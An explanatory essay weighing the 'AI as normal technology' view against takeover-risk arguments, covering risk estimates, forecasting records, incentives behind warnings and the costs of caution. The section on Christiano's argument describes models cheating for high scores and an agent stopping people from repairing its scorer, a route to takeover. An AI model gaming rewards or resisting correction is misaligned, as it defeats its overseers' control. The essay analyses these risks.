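Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they explain that their argument about slow diffusion was about jobs, and that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to change. Their view of misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how well society prepares. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect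 capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously. They still doubt that success on tasks that are easy to mark carries over to open-ended ones. In their first test of agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote.

Some critics predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In one experiment, Claude raised more for charity than professional fundraisers, but this did not test the prediction because the sums were only pennies.

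Critics also question the choice of historical comparison. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a forum post, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project dispute six of the original essay's claims, including the claim that people can keep AI under control without solving alignment. The adoption figures can't settle these disputes, because both sides expect adoption to look ordinary for some time.

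### Resilience or restriction

Because they see AI as a normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest mainly in resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They are wary of "extraordinary" interventions, meaning those that restrict companies because of harms that have not yet happened, burden people who did not cause the harms, or bypass normal lawmaking.

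Critics mainly compare AI with nuclear weapons. Governments can control nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but the techniques for building AI are widely known, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict open models, then perhaps paid access to closed ones, and repeat the process with each new technology. If restrictions delay access by only a few months, they argue, the priority should be to prepare for everyone having these abilities.

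Critics also point out that defenders have adapted before. For years, automated tools have been far better than unaided people at finding some software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and they became standard among defenders, who had better access to the systems they were testing. The US government tried to restrict encryption in the 1990s, then backed down, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

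Defences have to diffuse too, which is a serious difficulty for the critics' argument. If organisations are slow to adopt AI for their ordinary work, hospitals and schools will probably be slow to adopt it for security. If criminals take three months to learn a new method of attack and most hospitals take 24 months to install a defence against it, those hospitals are exposed for 21 months. If a restriction delays the criminals by six months while hospitals start work at once, the exposure falls to 15 months. The restriction is then worth having, even though most of the protection has to come from resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that limited access could help in the short run, so the two sides may disagree less in practice than their slogans suggest.

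Resilience would also help less if an AI system became too powerful for people to stop. Backups can help a hospital recover from a hack, but they would not give people back control of their government. For someone who considers such an outcome plausible, preventing it matters more than recovering from attacks.

### What the probabilities mean

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and an engineer can use a model of a bridge to calculate the chance that it will fail. There are no past AI takeovers to count and no comparable model of one, so the estimates are personal judgements.

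Paul Christiano, one of the people most worried about an AI takeover, worked on alignment at OpenAI, runs the Alignment Research Center and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In three lectures he gave in Toronto that November, he agrees with the critics that any figure for the likelihood of a takeover is subjective (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He says there is no quantitative model of a takeover and no set of similar past events to compare it with. He still thinks there is a high risk of a takeover within three years.

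Published estimates vary widely, partly because they answer different questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for estimates from AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports the estimate of Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), citing Gizmodo, reports Christiano's September figures.

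| Source of estimate | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38 percent |
| AI experts in the same study | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3 percent |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No date | 5 percent |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI causes human extinction | Ten years | More than 10 percent |
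| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | Three years | 15 percent |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if people build AI as fast and easily as they can | No single date | About 50 percent |

The group figures are medians. Christiano's figures, in the last row, are easy to misquote. He hopes the actual risk is much lower because he does not think people will build AI in the fastest way possible, but he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. He also counts a takeover as a catastrophe even if people survive it, so his figures can't be compared directly with estimates of extinction.

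In Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Patel summarises another of Christiano's estimates as a one in three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows progress. This is an estimate of what AI could do, and it doesn't cover whether such a system would try.

Christiano's September figures also imply that the annual risk will rise. He gave a 4 percent chance of catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15 percent within three. A constant risk of 4 percent a year would add up to only 11.5 percent over three years, so the risk in the second and third years would have to average about 6 percent.

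### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have often underestimated AI's progress on tests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 study, superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent on average, and AI experts put it at 8.6 percent. OpenAI and Google announced results at that standard in July 2025. AISI also underestimated progress when it predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest cyber range.

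Predictions about AI's effect on ordinary work, by contrast, have overestimated how quickly it would come. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ many radiologists, as someone who expected AI to improve quickly but spread slowly would have predicted.

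We can learn little about catastrophe from either record. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked its participants' short-term predictions, it found no clear relationship between accuracy and belief in existential risk. Answers about the distant future can also change with the way a question is framed. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave 2047 as the median date for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave 2116.

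A few years without a catastrophe won't settle which forecasts are right. Suppose someone thinks two forecasters are equally likely to be right, one who puts the three-year risk at 15 percent and one who puts it at 0.1 percent. After three years without a catastrophe, that person should still give the first forecaster a 46 percent chance of having been right.

Christiano's estimates of the risk have changed less than they appear to, but his timeline has shortened. In Fortune's *AI has a '10 or 20% chance' of conquering humanity* (2023), he already put the risk at up to 50 percent shortly after AI reached human level. In a 2023 interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave a 15 percent chance of extremely powerful AI by 2030 and a 40 percent chance by 2040. He now considers it reasonably likely within a year. By contrast, the expert panel that the Forecasting Research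 Institute surveyed in spring 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, using a demanding definition and assuming it arrives this century. However, the institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is underestimating progress.

The economist Tyler Cowen asks why people who expect disaster don't short the market, that is, bet on prices falling. Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* discusses this challenge. One reason is that the bet pays only if prices fall while there is still time to spend the winnings. Long-term interest rates are a better test, because people who expected to die soon would save less and borrow more, which would push rates up. Shapira titles that part of the discussion "Where Cowen Has Me". Low rates would show that few investors expect catastrophe, though investors could be wrong about something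 that has never happened.

An estimate that is too uncertain to trust can also still matter for a decision. If the superforecasters' figure of 0.38 percent is right, a measure that removed a tenth of the risk would save about 3 million lives on average in a world of 8 billion people. That could justify a cheap precaution, but not every expensive one, because nobody knows whether a given measure would remove a tenth of the risk or none of it.

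### Christiano's argument

Christiano disclaims his own numbers, so the argument behind them deserves more attention. It starts with the claim, as he and Wiblin summarise it, that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

The second step in his argument is that AI may soon automate AI research. He thinks full automation could bring more progress in algorithms in six months than there has been in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. To show how fast AI is already improving, he cited a test of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. Infobae reports that AI could do fewer than 2 percent of them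 acceptably a year ago and can now do about 40 percent.

The third step is that much more capable systems with the same habits could overpower their developers. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, but he acknowledges that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take full control.

The strongest objections concern those two missing parts. An agent seeking a better score has a reason to interfere with the scorer, but overthrowing a government would be a very indirect way to do it. The usual reply is that people would repair the scorer, so an agent that wanted to keep its high score would benefit from stopping them. That motive is coherent, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that models cheat, and no incident so far shows a model acting on it at anything close to that scale.

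Christiano answers that waiting for clear evidence would be dangerous. He thinks current fixes are only partial and, according to Zvi, worries that slowing down later would be hard because somebody might steal a very powerful system while its developers held it back. He therefore wants to slow down now, while companies improve their security. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sees no credible scenario for human extinction in the near term, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, although he thinks AI could worsen cyber attacks, biological weapons and disinformation. Someone who agrees with Marcus would still have reason to support better security, but much less reason to stop training.

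### Who benefits from the warnings?

A company that warns its product could overpower humanity also advertises the product's power. Warnings can help it win rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, or limits on open-weight models that compete with its own. They can also protect a country's lead. Amodei's call to slow down came with support for tighter controls on chip sales to China, and Rest of World reported that China rejected it. Infobae notes Gizmodo's point that urgency also helps some AI safety organisations raise money, though Gizmodo thought it would be cynical to stop at that explanation.

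*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies compare their technology to nuclear weapons, then use talk of an arms race and speculative existential risks to discard long-established safety thresholds. If so, warnings about these risks could make AI less safe even if the risks are real.

A warning is weaker evidence when the speaker has a motive to give it even if it is false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is real. A company would warn of it 90 percent of the time if it were real and 60 percent of the time if it were not, because warnings are good for business. Hearing the warning should raise that person's estimate only to about 14 percent. If the company would warn only 10 percent of the time when the danger was not real, the same warning should raise the estimate to 50 percent.

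Some of the people warning about AI do have less to gain. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that it and OpenAI were racing to build systems they could not fully control, and later pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. A day after joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, Christiano said that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. They could still be mistaken, or care about their reputations, but a sales pitch is a poor explanation of what they said.

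Some people also have motives for playing the danger down. Jensen Huang complained that "doomer" talk was scaring people away from investing in AI, The Indian Express reports. He was then chief executive of Nvidia, which earns most of its money from AI chips. None of this shows who is right, but it is a good reason to prefer evidence that outsiders can check. Unlike Anthropic's redacted evidence about the speed of its research, AISI's hacking tests and Hugging Face's account of the attack on its own servers don't depend on trusting an AI company's forecasts.

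### Does catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Critics also complain that fear of extinction takes attention from harms people already suffer, such as fake sexual images, biased hiring software and lost jobs. The Indian Express cites a YouGov survey that shows how common this fear is, with more than a third of respondents concerned that AI would end human life on Earth.

There is evidence against the claim that warnings about existential risk from AI make people care less about its other harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more.

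These experiments measured opinion, but critics are often concerned about money and legislators' time, which are more limited. The political pressure to postpone the EU's rules for high-risk AI came largely from worries about competitiveness, so the postponement is not a clear example of displacement. A convincing example would be a regulator that moved staff from discrimination cases to catastrophic risk and then investigated fewer complaints.

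Some measures help address both present harms and future risks. Incident reports can reveal a biased model as well as one that escapes its test environment, though audits designed to find dangerous hacking may miss discrimination. The argument that AI is a normal technology does not justify neglecting present harms. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that the argument does not extend to laws on harms that AI is causing now, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

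### The victims of caution

Caution can also lead to deaths, although the victims are harder to identify than those of an accident. If AI could halve the roughly 10 million deaths that cancer causes each year, each year of delay would mean about 5 million preventable deaths. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars as a current example, because they consider the cars safer than human drivers. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If self-driving cars did a tenth of the driving and halved the deaths on those journeys, they would save about 2,000 lives a year.

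Cities could still license self-driving cars during a pause in frontier AI development. According to Outlook India's *AI’s Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026), Amodei suggested at a summit in February 2026 that AI could have a much larger economic effect even if development froze at its current level, because companies were so slow to use it.

The harm from delaying AI models depends on what is limiting their benefits. Suppose hospitals can run trials of 100 new drugs a year, current models help researchers propose 150, and the next models would raise that to 300. Delaying the next models would not reduce the number of drugs in trials. It would still lead to more deaths if those models were better at picking drugs that work, or if regulators had made trials much faster. Kapoor and colleagues want trials to be made faster, and criticise people who point to slow trials as if that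 ended the discussion.

Two of the critics' arguments are in tension. If AI's effects will take decades because institutions change slowly, a pause of a few months should do little harm. A short pause would cause millions of deaths only if new models can change the world quickly, in which case slow diffusion protects less against harm. A critic can avoid the contradiction by expecting benefits to spread slowly and opposing only long or permanent restrictions.

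RAND, an American research organisation, argues that AI's value will depend on how much benefit remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and wider disruption. A disaster might also make the public reject useful AI for years, so someone who mainly wants faster medical progress could support some precautions for that reason alone.

### Which premises divide the two sides?

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested whether optimists and pessimists about AI simply value different things. They studied 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent people in AI, and used language models to break each guest's argument into premises. They then used the models to compare opposing arguments in pairs and look for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the others were resolved.

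On existential risk, 40 percent of the root disagreements were about causes, 26 percent about forecasts, 19 percent about present facts and 11 percent about values. Present facts made up a larger share of the premises in the arguments, at 39 percent. On employment, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts, mostly because guests disagreed about whether AI would create new jobs as earlier technologies had.

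Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can guarantee control of superintelligence. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun expects good AI systems to provide countermeasures against bad ones, as has happened with earlier technologies, while Yampolskiy thinks there is no second chance with an existential risk.

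The results have limits because guests on one podcast don't represent everyone in the debate. They may share values that other people don't, particularly about how much economic growth is worth. The method also relies on language models to fill in premises that speakers left unstated, although two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked. But Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project with opposing experts also traced the disagreement mainly to differing views about causes and forecasts. Those experts discussed the issue for months but hardly moved closer together.

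Some of these disagreements will be settled over time, such as how quickly AI research speeds up or how many firms adopt agents. But waiting is a poor way to find out whether people could recover from losing control of a very capable system, because if Yampolskiy is right that they could not, they would learn this too late to correct the mistake.
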